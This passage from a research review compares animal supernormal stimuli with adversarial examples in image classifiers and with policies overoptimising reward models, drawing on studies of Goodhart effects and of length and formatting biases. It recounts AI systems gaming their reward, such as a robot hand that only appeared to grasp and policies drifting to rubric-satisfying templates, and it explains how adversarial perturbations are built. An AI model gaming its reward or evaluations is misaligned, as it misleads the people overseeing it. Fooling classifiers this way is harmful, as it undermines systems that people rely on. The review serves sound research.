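Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to a picture that would give it a chosen wrong label. They succeeded with every picture they tried, including a school bus that the classifier then labeled an ostrich. On handwritten digits, changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel made a network misread every one. With random noise more than ten times as strong, people could hardly read the digits, but the network still classified half of them correctly.

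Some of the altered pictures also fooled networks that had started from different weights or learned from different examples, though sometimes at a low rate. Digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly larger one 6.6% of the time, while stronger random noise never fooled the larger one.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, explained the effect with simple arithmetic. Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of *n* pixel values and that the average weight has size *m*. If every pixel changes by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score rises by

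ε × m × n

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose a classifier's score is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights 0.01 in size. Changing each number by 0.007, which is barely visible, in the direction that raises the score increases it by about 10.5. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.03. Real networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like them for the same approach to work. Their method changes every pixel by ε, using only the sign of each slope to choose the direction. It made a digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

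The method of Goodfellow and colleagues uses arithmetic close to that of peak shift. In the overlap model, an exaggerated stimulus changes each receptor's activation in proportion to the receptor's weight. Their method instead changes every pixel by the same amount, however small its weight, which spreads the exaggeration too thinly for people to see. When they altered images of 3s and 7s this way, a simple classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. The added pattern did not look like anything that distinguishes a 3 from a 7.

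Even so, an adversarial example is not usually a supernormal stimulus. The altered bus image only has to score higher as an ostrich than as a bus, whereas a supernormal stimulus would have to score higher as an ostrich than images of real ostriches do.

### Real but fragile features

The added patterns look meaningless to people, but they may contain information that classifiers use. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that classifiers use features that predict the label but that a tiny change to the picture can reverse. Let *y* be 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and let φ(x) be the strength of a feature in picture x. The feature is useful if *y*φ(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is "non-robust" if that average is no longer positive after an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each picture.

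To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes, and altered each one slightly so that a classifier gave it a wrong label. They then adopted the wrong label as the correct one. A picture that people would call a dog might now carry the label "cat". They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with their true labels:

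| Training pictures | Correct on ordinary photographs |
|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered, with a randomly chosen label | 63.3% |
| Altered, with the same wrong label for every member of a class | 43.7% |

Guessing would give 10%. The last result is the most striking because a network that learned only what people can see in those pictures would have been wrong nearly every time. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps a classifier recognize cats.

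These features resemble sign stimuli, since a cue can be reliable in nature and still be easy to fake. People are also poor judges of the cues another detector uses, just as we cannot distinguish some colours that birds can. But the experiment does not measure whether the altered dog has more of the hidden cat feature than a real cat has. If it has about the same amount, the altered dog mimics the cat feature rather than exaggerating it.

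Not all adversarial examples work this way. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) compared each network they attacked with four others that had the same design and training but different starting weights. If an alteration also changed the other networks' outputs, they took it to involve features of the data. Otherwise they called it a bug in that one network. Weak attacks often relied on bugs, while stronger ones relied mainly on features. Bugs were also less stable. After cropping, flipping or slight rotation, about 86% of pictures chosen to fool only one network went back to their true label, while ordinary adversarial pictures kept the false label about 95% of the time.

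The bugs resemble the error Kamo's networks made when they accepted a version of the wrong male they had not been trained on.

The cause of adversarial examples is still in dispute. Ilyas and colleagues also made a cleaned set of pictures that contained mainly the features a robust network uses, and found that ordinary training on it gave some resistance to attack. Crawford and colleagues repeated this with a stronger test. Under attack, only 2.0% of the answers from a network trained on the cleaned pictures remained correct, compared with 61.6% for a network trained directly on adversarial examples. They concluded that the cleaned pictures still contained fragile features.

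Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, write that there is no consensus on the mechanism behind adversarial examples. They suspect superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. In toy networks, superposition and robustness each changed when they altered the other. In a full-sized image classifier, they tested only the effect of robustness on superposition, so their evidence is weaker there.

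### Unrecognisable images with near-certain labels

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used artificial selection, much as Enquist and Arak had with simulated males, to produce images that did not have to stay close to a photograph. A program altered images at random and kept any that received higher confidence for some label than the previous best. When it altered pixels one by one, the images looked like television static, yet a classifier trained on ImageNet gave 45 of its 1,000 labels to such images with at least 99% confidence. When the program built images from regular patterns instead, the median confidence across all labels reached 88%.

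Many of the patterned images contained recognisable fragments. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" combined orange with the blue of water. Nguyen and colleagues explain that evolution only had to produce the features that distinguish a class, not the rest of the object. The red rod similarly leaves out most of the gull. Some images repeated one feature many times, and removing the extra copies often lowered the network's confidence slightly, as cue summation predicts. This suggests that the network gave little weight to whether a feature appeared the right number of times, such as two ears on a fox.

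These images are better candidates for exaggeration than the altered bus, but the confidence figures can't show whether the classifier responds to them more strongly than to natural images. The median confidence of 88% was similar to the figure for natural images, and confidence cannot go above 100%. If a classifier already assigns 99.9% confidence to a real baseball, its confidence can barely rise for a fake one. Raw scores have no upper limit, so they would allow a better comparison.

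Nguyen and colleagues also retrained the networks, giving the fooling images a label of their own. With handwritten digits this did not help, even after 15 rounds, because the evolutionary algorithm produced new fooling images every time. With ImageNet, one round reduced the median confidence from 88% to 12%. They suspect the retrained ImageNet network learned to recognise the style of the patterned images, which are easier to tell from photographs than from digits. Selection against one kind of false object may therefore not protect against other kinds.

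### Confidence far from the training data

Many networks are made of units whose output is zero until their input passes a threshold and then rises in a straight line. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that its possible inputs divide into regions and its scores change linearly within each one. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that multiplying nearly any input by a large enough number makes these networks assign nearly full confidence to some label.

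The proof depends on what happens along a straight line leading away from zero. The network has a finite number of flat regions, and each is convex, so a line that leaves a region cannot return to it. The line must therefore enter a last region and stay there. In that region, the lead of label A over label B for the input αx is

f_A(αx) − f_B(αx) = α(v_A − v_B)·x + (a_A − a_B)

where the v's are the slopes of the two scores and the a's are constants. If A has the larger slope in the direction of x, its lead grows in proportion to α and the confidence approaches 100%.

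A network with a single unit is enough to see this. Suppose it has learned to tell "lamp on" from "lamp off" by brightness, which ran from 0 to 1 in training, and that the lead of "on" over "off" is 4 × max(0, brightness − 0.5) − 1:

| Brightness | Lead of "on" | Probability of "on" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | −1 | 27% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 | 9 | 99.99% |

The network classifies a lamp three times as bright as any in its training data with higher confidence than it does the brightest training lamp. Rats responded similarly to noise beyond the rewarded level. In the network's case, the extra brightness does exaggerate the feature that separated the two classes.

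The theorem also applies to images that contain no object to exaggerate. Hein and colleagues took images of random noise, which resembled none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and multiplied their pixel values until a classifier was 99.9% confident in one label. The median factor needed was only 8.1. The classifier became confident because that label's score rose fastest as the pixel values grew.

Real pictures cannot be brighter than white, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them. But even after the multiplied noise was clipped to the permitted range, the classifier was more than 95% confident about 99.9% of the images.

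Radial basis function networks avoid this problem because each score is a sum of bell curves centred on the training examples. Far from all the examples, the curves fall to zero and every label gets equal confidence. Spence's two gradients fall away in the same way, which is why they could not explain the rats' behaviour.

Hein and colleagues also added noise images to the training, altered each one to make the network as confident as possible, and then penalised that confidence. Average confidence on such images fell from 100% to about 11%, close to an even split among ten classes, and accuracy on real photographs did not drop. Multiplying noise could still make the retrained network 99.9% confident, but the median factor needed was now 45.3.

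### Images that look exaggerated

Feature visualisation applies the gradient search to a network's internal units as well as its labels, to find out what they respond to. *Sensory Optimization* (Evans, 2019) describes units in the middle layers for which the search produces images that look like pointed dog snouts or the tops of screws. It compares these images to the superstimuli of animal behaviour research. The images are simplified, unlike the training photographs, and excite the units intensely.

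The procedure is similar to the one that makes unrecognisable images. Nguyen and colleagues also produced fooling images by gradient search, and found that penalising extreme pixel values made the images easier to recognise but slightly lowered the network's confidence. The search method can therefore affect whether the result looks like an exaggerated fox or like static as much as the network does.

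The resulting images also depend on the network's training data. Deep Dream, a variant that excites a whole layer at once, tends to fill pictures with dogs if the network was trained on ImageNet, which includes 120 breeds. A network trained on images of places produces arches and windows. This dependence on training would make a bias comparable to peak shift, but these two cases don't separate the effect of having to tell breeds apart from the effect of seeing many dogs.

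Robust training gives a cleaner test because it can use the same photographs as ordinary training. At each step, engineers find the small change to a picture that most increases the network's error, then train the network to label the altered picture correctly. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, maximised the class scores of networks trained this way. The images looked like dogs, birds and insects, and changing a picture of a horse to raise its "zebra" score added stripes. An ordinary classifier can switch its label from "horse" to "zebra" after a change that people can't see.

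The stripes show the effect of training a network not to rely on fragile features. A search then has to increase features that are hard to fake with small changes, which are more often the ones people use. The zebra images are good candidates for exaggeration in the ethologists' sense, although one robust network that had to separate only horses from zebras relied partly on the background.

Santurkar and colleagues evaluated their images with the Inception Score, which is higher when a separate classifier labels images confidently and the images vary widely. They did not compare the network's own scores for its images and for photographs. Their images had an Inception Score of 259, compared with 233 for images from BigGAN, a leading image generator of the time, and 332 for real photographs. The images were therefore unusually easy to classify for artificial ones, but this result is not evidence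 that they were supernormal. They were also less realistic than BigGAN's, which did far better on a measure of statistical similarity to photographs. The robust network correctly labelled only 45% of ordinary ImageNet pictures.

By 2026, researchers were using feature visualisation to examine models of the brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* presents a face optimised to increase the predicted response in the face area, with a penalty for responses elsewhere to avoid an image that excited every area. Allowing colour as well as grey raised the predicted response only from 0.339 to 0.343 and added a fine pink and green texture over the face. The paper calls this texture adversarial. One image can evidently combine an exaggerated face with a pattern that has no visible connection to faces.

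### Neurons in the visual cortex

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used an artificial neural network as a model of the monkey visual system. They used the network's gradient to synthesise images that would excite chosen sites in V4, an area that processes shapes and textures. When they showed these images to monkeys, the sites fired above naturally occurring levels. These recordings are stronger evidence than the network's predictions alone.

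Carlos Ponce and colleagues reached a similar result in the same year without a model of the neuron. *XDream* (Xiao and Kreiman, 2020) describes the method, which combines an image generator with a genetic algorithm. The generator turns lists of numbers into pictures, a monkey looks at them, and an electrode records how strongly a neuron fires. The algorithm then creates the next generation from the lists whose pictures produced the strongest firing. Ponce's group found that the evolved pictures could excite neurons more than natural images did. The neuron corresponds to the reed warbler and the generator to the cuckoo, but each generation takes minutes.

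Judged by response strength, these images are supernormal for the neuron, but it is less clear what they exaggerate. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* notes that one visual neuron may respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. The natural object of a gull's egg-rolling is an egg, but a neuron that helps recognise many things may not have a natural object. Stronger firing in one neuron also may not change the monkey's behaviour.

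Verbal descriptions can now guide the search. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) used a digital twin, a network that predicts each neuron's response, to pick the 15 most and 15 least effective of 1.2 million photographs for each of 643 monkey neurons. A language model described the difference, and an image generator made new pictures from the description. For over 96% of the neurons, the new pictures exceeded the threshold for the top 5% of responses to natural images. This confirms that the descriptions captured something the neurons respond to. It is weaker evidence of supernormality than the 2019 recordings, however, because one natural image in 20 also reaches that threshold and the responses were the twin's predictions.

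The method also works in people. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) reports brain scans of people looking at images designed to activate particular brain regions. The images raised activity in those regions, and the ones for the face area contained recognisable parts of faces. The increase in activity does not show that the images excite a region more than any photograph does.

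Small adversarial changes to a picture affect living neurons as well. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) reports that such changes could completely alter the category preferred by a site in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The results suggest that every site there can be disrupted by a small change to any starting picture. Individual units in robustly trained networks were harder to disturb, although adversarial changes had led many researchers to regard the intelligence of networks as "alien" and "brittle", according to *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020). The monkeys may still have recognised the objects, since an animal can draw on many neurons and a change designed for one need not disrupt the rest.

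## What happens when a policy is optimised against a reward model, 2017 to 2026

Peak shift in pigeons comes from training on contrasts, and a reward model also learns almost entirely from contrasts. Simple algebra on its training rule shows why the score can keep rising for answers unlike any that a judge has seen, but finding out whether those answers are good requires an experiment.

### From pairs to a rising score

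With σ(z) as shorthand for 1 / (1 + e^−z), the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

where r is the score. If A is the answer that the judge preferred, training tries to reduce the loss

loss = −log σ(r(A) − r(B))

This is small when A already leads by a wide margin and large when B leads.

Suppose that the score is a weighted sum of an answer's features, r(x) = w·x. The lead of A over B is then z = w·(x_A − x_B). The slope of −log σ(z) is −(1 − σ(z)), so a small step downhill changes the weights to

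w_new = w_old + η(1 − P)(x_A − x_B)

where η sets the size of the step and P is the probability that the model gave to the judge's actual choice. Every step moves the weights along the difference between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

In an invented example, a judge prefers an answer with three citations and one error to an answer with two citations and two errors. The difference in citations and errors is (1, −1). If the weights start at zero and η is 0.5, P is 0.5 and the first step gives weights of 0.25 for citations and −0.25 for errors. The preferred answer now scores 0.5 and the rejected one 0. An answer with ten citations and one error scores 2.25, although nobody has judged one like it and readers might find it cluttered.

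After one pair, the weights are proportional to x_A − x_B, which corresponds to s+ − s− in the overlap model of animal discrimination, so this score also has no peak. An answer further along the same direction than the best answer in the training data scores higher, if anyone can write it. Unlike the overlap model, the reward model takes smaller steps as it gets a pair right (a second step in the example would add only 0.19 to the weight for citations) and combines thousands of pairs. But more pairs do not give the score a peak. If judges prefer three citations to two but also prefer three to ten, a linear model can only compromise on the weight for citations, because a weighted sum cannot rise and then fall as citations increase.

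A deep network can represent a reward that peaks at three citations, because it computes its own features from the text and usually only its last layer is a weighted sum. To learn that peak, it needs training pairs in which answers with ten citations lose. Without them, the training loss does not determine how the network scores such answers, just as selection did not correct the hidden preferences of Kamo's simulated birds. The policy is also limited to combinations of features that some text can produce, much as an experimenter with pure colours cannot activate a pigeon's receptors in the ideal combination. The algebra therefore makes it plausible, but does not prove, that a deep network's reward keeps rising.

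### A stand-in for true value

In an early example from 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a robotic hand with human feedback, and it learned to look as if it were grasping a ball without actually grasping it. To measure how quickly such problems develop, researchers need to know how good a policy's answers really are at many stages of training, and human judgements are expensive.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced human judges with a reward model of 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights), which they called the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They optimised policies against the smaller models and scored the results with the gold model. The models were of the GPT-3 generation, so the exact figures are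 out of date, but researchers still use the design.

To measure how far a policy had moved, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability π(y) that the new policy gives to each answer y with the probability π₀(y) that the original policy gave it:

KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π₀(y))

If a policy gives only answers that used to make up a twentieth of its output, in the same proportions as before, each becomes 20 times as likely and the KL divergence is log 20, or about 3. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so they took its square root, d, as the distance. In best-of-n sampling, where the reward model picks the highest-scoring of n answers, the divergence is

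KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

As the distance grew, the score that the policy was optimised for kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. Two formulas fitted the gold score, measured from the original policy's average:

best-of-n sampling: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α determines the early gain and β determines the loss that eventually overtakes it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

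With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.3, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/2β, or about 1.67, and returns to zero at d = α/β, or about 3.33:

| n | KL divergence | Distance d | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.66 |
| 182,000 | 11.11 | 3.33 | 0 |

Choosing from four answers brings nearly three-quarters of the possible gain. Losing the whole gain again takes more than 4,000 times as many answers as reaching the peak, because the distance grows only with the square root of log n. Reinforcement learning can go further, since each step starts from the policy the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that it needed a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, so the distance is a poor way to compare the two methods.

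Larger reward models had a smaller β, so optimisation did less damage. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as much data brought an improvement, but going through the same data four times did not.

The size of the policy mattered less than expected. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy. The gap between the reward model's score and the gold score was also almost the same. Only two sizes were compared, but in this setup the damage depended mainly on the reward model.

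The experiment leaves out the kind of error the robotic hand exploited, in which the judges themselves are fooled. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may have correlated errors, so results with a gold model may not apply to people.

### Measurements on newer models

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models built on Qwen3, a family of open models. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and used best-of-n sampling with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The highest true value they could reach rose linearly with √(log M). For their smallest reward model, a straight line against √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation. A line against log M explained 99.0%, so the two fits are hard to tell apart, but a line against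 M itself explained only 57.1%.

Either way, raising the peak further soon takes far more comparisons. If the square-root formula continues to hold, another improvement as large as the one from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion.

Aouad and colleagues also derived a limit on the gain. If true values follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each possible answer has probability p of being relevant to a given prompt, then

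gain ≤ s√(2 × min(KL, log(1 + 2pM)))

The smaller of the two terms, the KL divergence and the term that depends on the data, sets the limit. Once the KL divergence is larger, moving the policy further cannot raise the limit but can still do harm. Real gold scores did not follow a bell curve exactly, but the predicted relationship with M still held.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, used reinforcement learning and a different kind of detector. The training score came from GPT-4o mini, which they prompted to check each answer against a rubric. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the policy's answers to questions from two benchmarks outside the training set. In the medical run with the largest policy, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%.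 The table gives the stronger judge's scores for all three sizes of policy:

| Policy parameters | Medical, peak | Medical, steps 400–600 | Research, peak | Research, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.8% | 16.3% | 50.3% | 34.4% |
| 4 billion | 27.9% | 23.2% | 63.2% | 41.6% |
| 8 billion | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |

Part of each decline may be due to chance, because the best of 30 measurements is likely to be inflated by luck. Chance could explain much of the medical decline, but is unlikely to explain a drop of 16 to 22 points on the research questions. Every policy declined, and larger policies were not consistently better or worse than smaller ones.

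The stronger judge can also be wrong. Yang and colleagues point out that a constant bias would shift the judge's curve without bending it, but they could not rule out errors that changed along with the policy's answers. As evidence against such errors, they note that the policy's late answers had become more uniform and looked like templates for satisfying the rubric.

Nobody trained this judge on pairs of answers for the task, so the decline does not depend on training a reward model on contrasts. The decline also appears in methods that train the policy directly on preferred and rejected answers, with no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted those results, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*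 (2026), cites work showing that quality inevitably rises and then falls under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. Peak shift is therefore at most one of several causes.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually quoted as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the ways this can happen into four:

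| Variant | How the measure fails | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also chooses lucky errors | The top answer out of many with noisy scores |
| Extremal | The highest scores lie where the usual relationship breaks down | A giant dummy egg |
| Causal | Somebody changes the measure without changing what it stands for | A teacher who alters grades |
| Adversarial | Another party with its own goals exploits the measure | People who breed cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones |

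The regressional kind is unavoidable with an imperfect measure, but usually mild. If true value and error are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, the expected true value of an answer with score u is

E(true value) = u × var(true value) / (var(true value) + var(error))

When the two variances are equal, half of any increase in the score reflects an increase in true value. True value lags behind the score but never falls as the score rises. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall in their curves mainly to the extremal kind. They give the example of a reward model that has learned to favour longer answers because longer answers were always better in its training data.

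A supernormal stimulus most resembles the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, especially the version that Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency, in which the detector has learned a simplified rule that works well enough over the usual range. An oystercatcher that prefers larger eggs will seldom choose badly among eggs that oystercatchers can lay. In their other version, a change of regime, the rule may be exactly right up to some boundary beyond which the world works differently. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above its design speed.

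A parasite's exaggerated signal is also adversarial, because the parasite gains from the host's mistake. A policy in training is harder to classify, because it can drift towards high scores without representing the reward model as something to exploit. Gao and colleagues did not think their 2022 models were capable of deliberate manipulation, and they warned that their formulas might fail for models that were.

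### When rare errors are enormous

Training usually penalises a policy for moving away from the original policy, as measured by KL divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an extreme error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

Suppose that the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. A policy could copy the original except that one answer in 1,000 has an error above 1,000. This would raise the average score by at least about 1. The KL divergence would be only about

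0.001 × log(0.001 / 0.000000001) ≈ 0.014

If the chance of an error above t were e^−t instead, the same change would require a divergence of about 0.99. With the heavy tail, the policy could make these answers even rarer and more extreme, keeping the higher score while the divergence shrank towards zero. Since nearly all its answers would be the same as before, their average true value would hardly change. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

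They also proved the opposite for errors that have light tails and are independent of true value. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty raises true value without limit too.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 chatbot-written texts were close to a bell curve, which suggests light tails. Its scores for random strings of text were ambiguous. They then searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it for 1% of answers would produce a KL divergence of over 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so it could have missed strings with much higher scores.

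Overoptimisation should not occur when a reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, yet Gao and colleagues had observed it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent. Perhaps answers with very high errors tend to have features that people dislike. It is also possible that the reward models in the earlier study had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find such errors in the open models.

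Even an unbiased reward model can fail if its errors depend on an answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the model scores very good and very bad answers exactly but makes large random errors on answers near the average. The highest scores then go to near-average answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) similarly argues that performance depends on how accurately the reward model scores the best answers, which its average accuracy may not reflect.

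True value that rises and then falls as selection gets stronger is weak evidence of anything like a supernormal stimulus. Heavy-tailed noise can produce the same curve without any exaggeration, because moderate selection finds better answers while extreme selection finds answers with rare, large scoring errors. The two explanations differ in how far the curve can fall. If errors are independent of true value, picking the highest-scoring answer can never make average true value worse than picking at random, because a better answer is always more likely to score highly. A fall below the starting level would mean that high scores and low value go together, as they do for an egg too large to be real.

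### Proxy failure in animals and machines

The most ambitious comparison of animals and machines comes from John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*. They argue that one mechanism, which they call proxy failure, accounts for Goodhart's law and similar effects in biology, economics and AI. A regulator has a goal and rewards or selects agents according to a proxy for it. The regulator need not be a person. Their cases include:

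| Case | Goal | Proxy | How agents raise the proxy alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi in 1902 | Fewer rats | Rat tails handed in for a bounty | People breed rats |
| Mate choice in some fish | A healthy mate | Red colour | Males make cheaper pigments |
| Newborn marsupials | Healthy young | Speed in reaching a teat | Young develop oversized forearms |
| Addiction | Wellbeing | Dopamine signals | Drugs act on the signal directly |

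Training against a reward model fits the same scheme, with the developer as regulator, the score as proxy and the policy as agent. John and colleagues list AI among their examples but leave a full analysis of it to others.

They hold that pressure towards failure arises when the proxy has consequences for the agents and can be raised in ways partly independent of the goal. Agents need not intend this, since random variation and selection will eventually find the easiest way to raise the proxy. Nearly every detector meets these conditions, which limits what the theory can predict. The theory also covers much more than supernormal stimuli. The marsupials' forearms and the drugs are plausible exaggerations, but a farmed rat's tail is not exaggerated, and a fish that uses a red pigment that is easier to obtain is closer to a mimic.

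Optimising for a proxy does not always lead to failure. John and colleagues argue that selection on the regulator, the system that uses the proxy to pursue a goal, keeps the proxy tied to that goal. Females that are misled by deceptive signals leave fewer offspring, and a company that rewards the wrong things may go bankrupt. No such selection acts on a reward model that scores bad answers highly while the policy is being trained, although its developers may later replace it.

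The detector can also be a person. *Machine Love* argues that recommender systems create super-stimuli by optimising for what users choose, on the assumption that people's choices show what is good for them. This assumption works well enough in an ordinary environment, but the more a system can shape people's choices, the less those choices reveal about their needs.

The journal published the article with responses from other researchers. In one of them, *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) argue that a varied and changing set of proxies limits the harm. The brain, for instance, has separate circuits for feeding, drinking and mating, and they think trouble starts when one goal takes over, as in addiction. They recommend similar diversity among AI systems, but their evidence comes from brains, human groups and game-playing programs,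 not from reward models.

Another commentator objected that words such as "goal" and "agent" are misleading for systems without intentions, and preferred to describe proxy failure as a feature of adaptive control. A third disputed the story of the rats, arguing that the count of dead rats was better understood as part of an exploitative colonial project than as a faulty proxy.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth asks when maximising a proxy does harm. Neth starts from a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell in which the proxy leaves out some of the things that matter. Resources in the model are limited, so maximising the proxy drives everything it omits to the lowest possible level. Reward models may have similar omissions. A linear reward model gives no weight to a feature that preferred and rejected answers always have to the same degree, so the policy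 can give up that feature without lowering its score.

In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + y, neither quantity can go below zero, and resources limit them to 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The proxy counts only x. Maximising it leads to x = 4.25 and y = 0, for a true value of 4.25. This is worse than a starting point of (3, 3), where true value is 6, but slightly better than one of (2, 2), where it is 4. Neth concludes that optimising the proxy is not guaranteed to cause harm in the 2020 model, because the result depends on how low the omitted quantity can go. Even when the final result is a gain, the optimiser may have passed through a better state. If it starts at (2, 2) and raises x as far as it can before lowering y, it reaches (4, 2), where true value is 6, before falling to 4.25.

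## Which cues reward models overvalue, 2022 to 2026

Researchers can find out which features a reward model overvalues by using the method that ethologists used on gull chicks. They change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and check whether the score changes. Ethologists also asked how the response changes as a feature grows, whether the effects of different features add together, and whether the animal could have encountered the exaggerated form before. Most studies of reward models test only whether the feature raises the score.

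Human raters complicate the comparison with animals because they are detectors too, and the reward model learns from their choices. A reward model that overvalues lists may have copied that preference from its raters, or training may have introduced it.

### Length

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three sets of comparisons. They then generated eight answers to each prompt and correlated the answers' lengths with their scores:

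| Source of the comparisons | Longer answer won in training | Correlation of length with score |
|---|---|---|
| People judging answers to questions | 55.7% | 0.72 |
| Upvotes on a technical forum | 59.6% | 0.55 |
| Machine-generated preferences about chat | 63.1% | 0.67 |

The training data favoured longer answers only slightly, but the reward models' scores correlated strongly with length. When Singhal and colleagues trained a policy against the first reward model, the policy's average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. Only 2% of the gain in score came from higher scores for answers of similar length.

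The training answers averaged 169 tokens, so the score was still rising beyond the average training length. For chat, the policy's answers reached 94 tokens, about twice the training average of 45. But some training answers must have been longer than average, so these figures don't show what happens beyond the longest of them. The researchers also didn't hold quality fixed, and a longer answer may contain more information.

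In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) varied the length of correct answers to test five open reward models, four of them recent and close to the best available. For each school mathematics question, they generated a short correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded correct one (477 words). A reward model with no length bias would pick the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer was padded. The older model picked the correct answer more often when it was padded, but several of the newer ones picked it less often, and so sometimes scored a short incorrect answer above a padded correct one.

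Developers had selected the newer models' training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected. Huff's rats showed a similar reversal when the louder noise went unrewarded. But on a broad benchmark, one of the newer models still tended to give longer answers higher scores (a correlation of 0.27, compared with 0.61 for the older model), perhaps because longer answers to open questions are often better. The mathematics test also used only two lengths of correct answer, so it can't show whether the score peaks between them.

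### Lists, bold type and emojis

Formatting is easier to isolate, because an experimenter can delete it without touching the words. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers that contained a feature such as bold type and removed it, making 200 pairs for each feature. A detector that ignored the feature would choose the decorated version half the time. The table gives the results for GPT-4 Turbo, which they prompted to act as a judge, and for two open reward models:

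| Feature | GPT-4 Turbo | FsfairX | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold type | 89.5% | 95.5% | 98% |
| Lists | 75.75% | 68.5% | 50.5% |
| Emojis | 86.75% | 15% | 55% |
| Links | 87.25% | 64.5% | 27% |

All three models strongly favoured bold type, but they differed on emojis as sharply as bird species differ in their responses to the colour of a foreign egg. These models are now old, so the experiment's design is more useful today than its percentages.

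Zhang and colleagues also changed the history of the detector. They deleted every example with bold type or lists from a set of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. They then trained others on the same data plus a few pairs in which the formatted version won:

| Formatted pairs added | Preference for bold, after adding bold pairs | Preference for lists, after adding list pairs |
|---|---|---|
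| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% of the data | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

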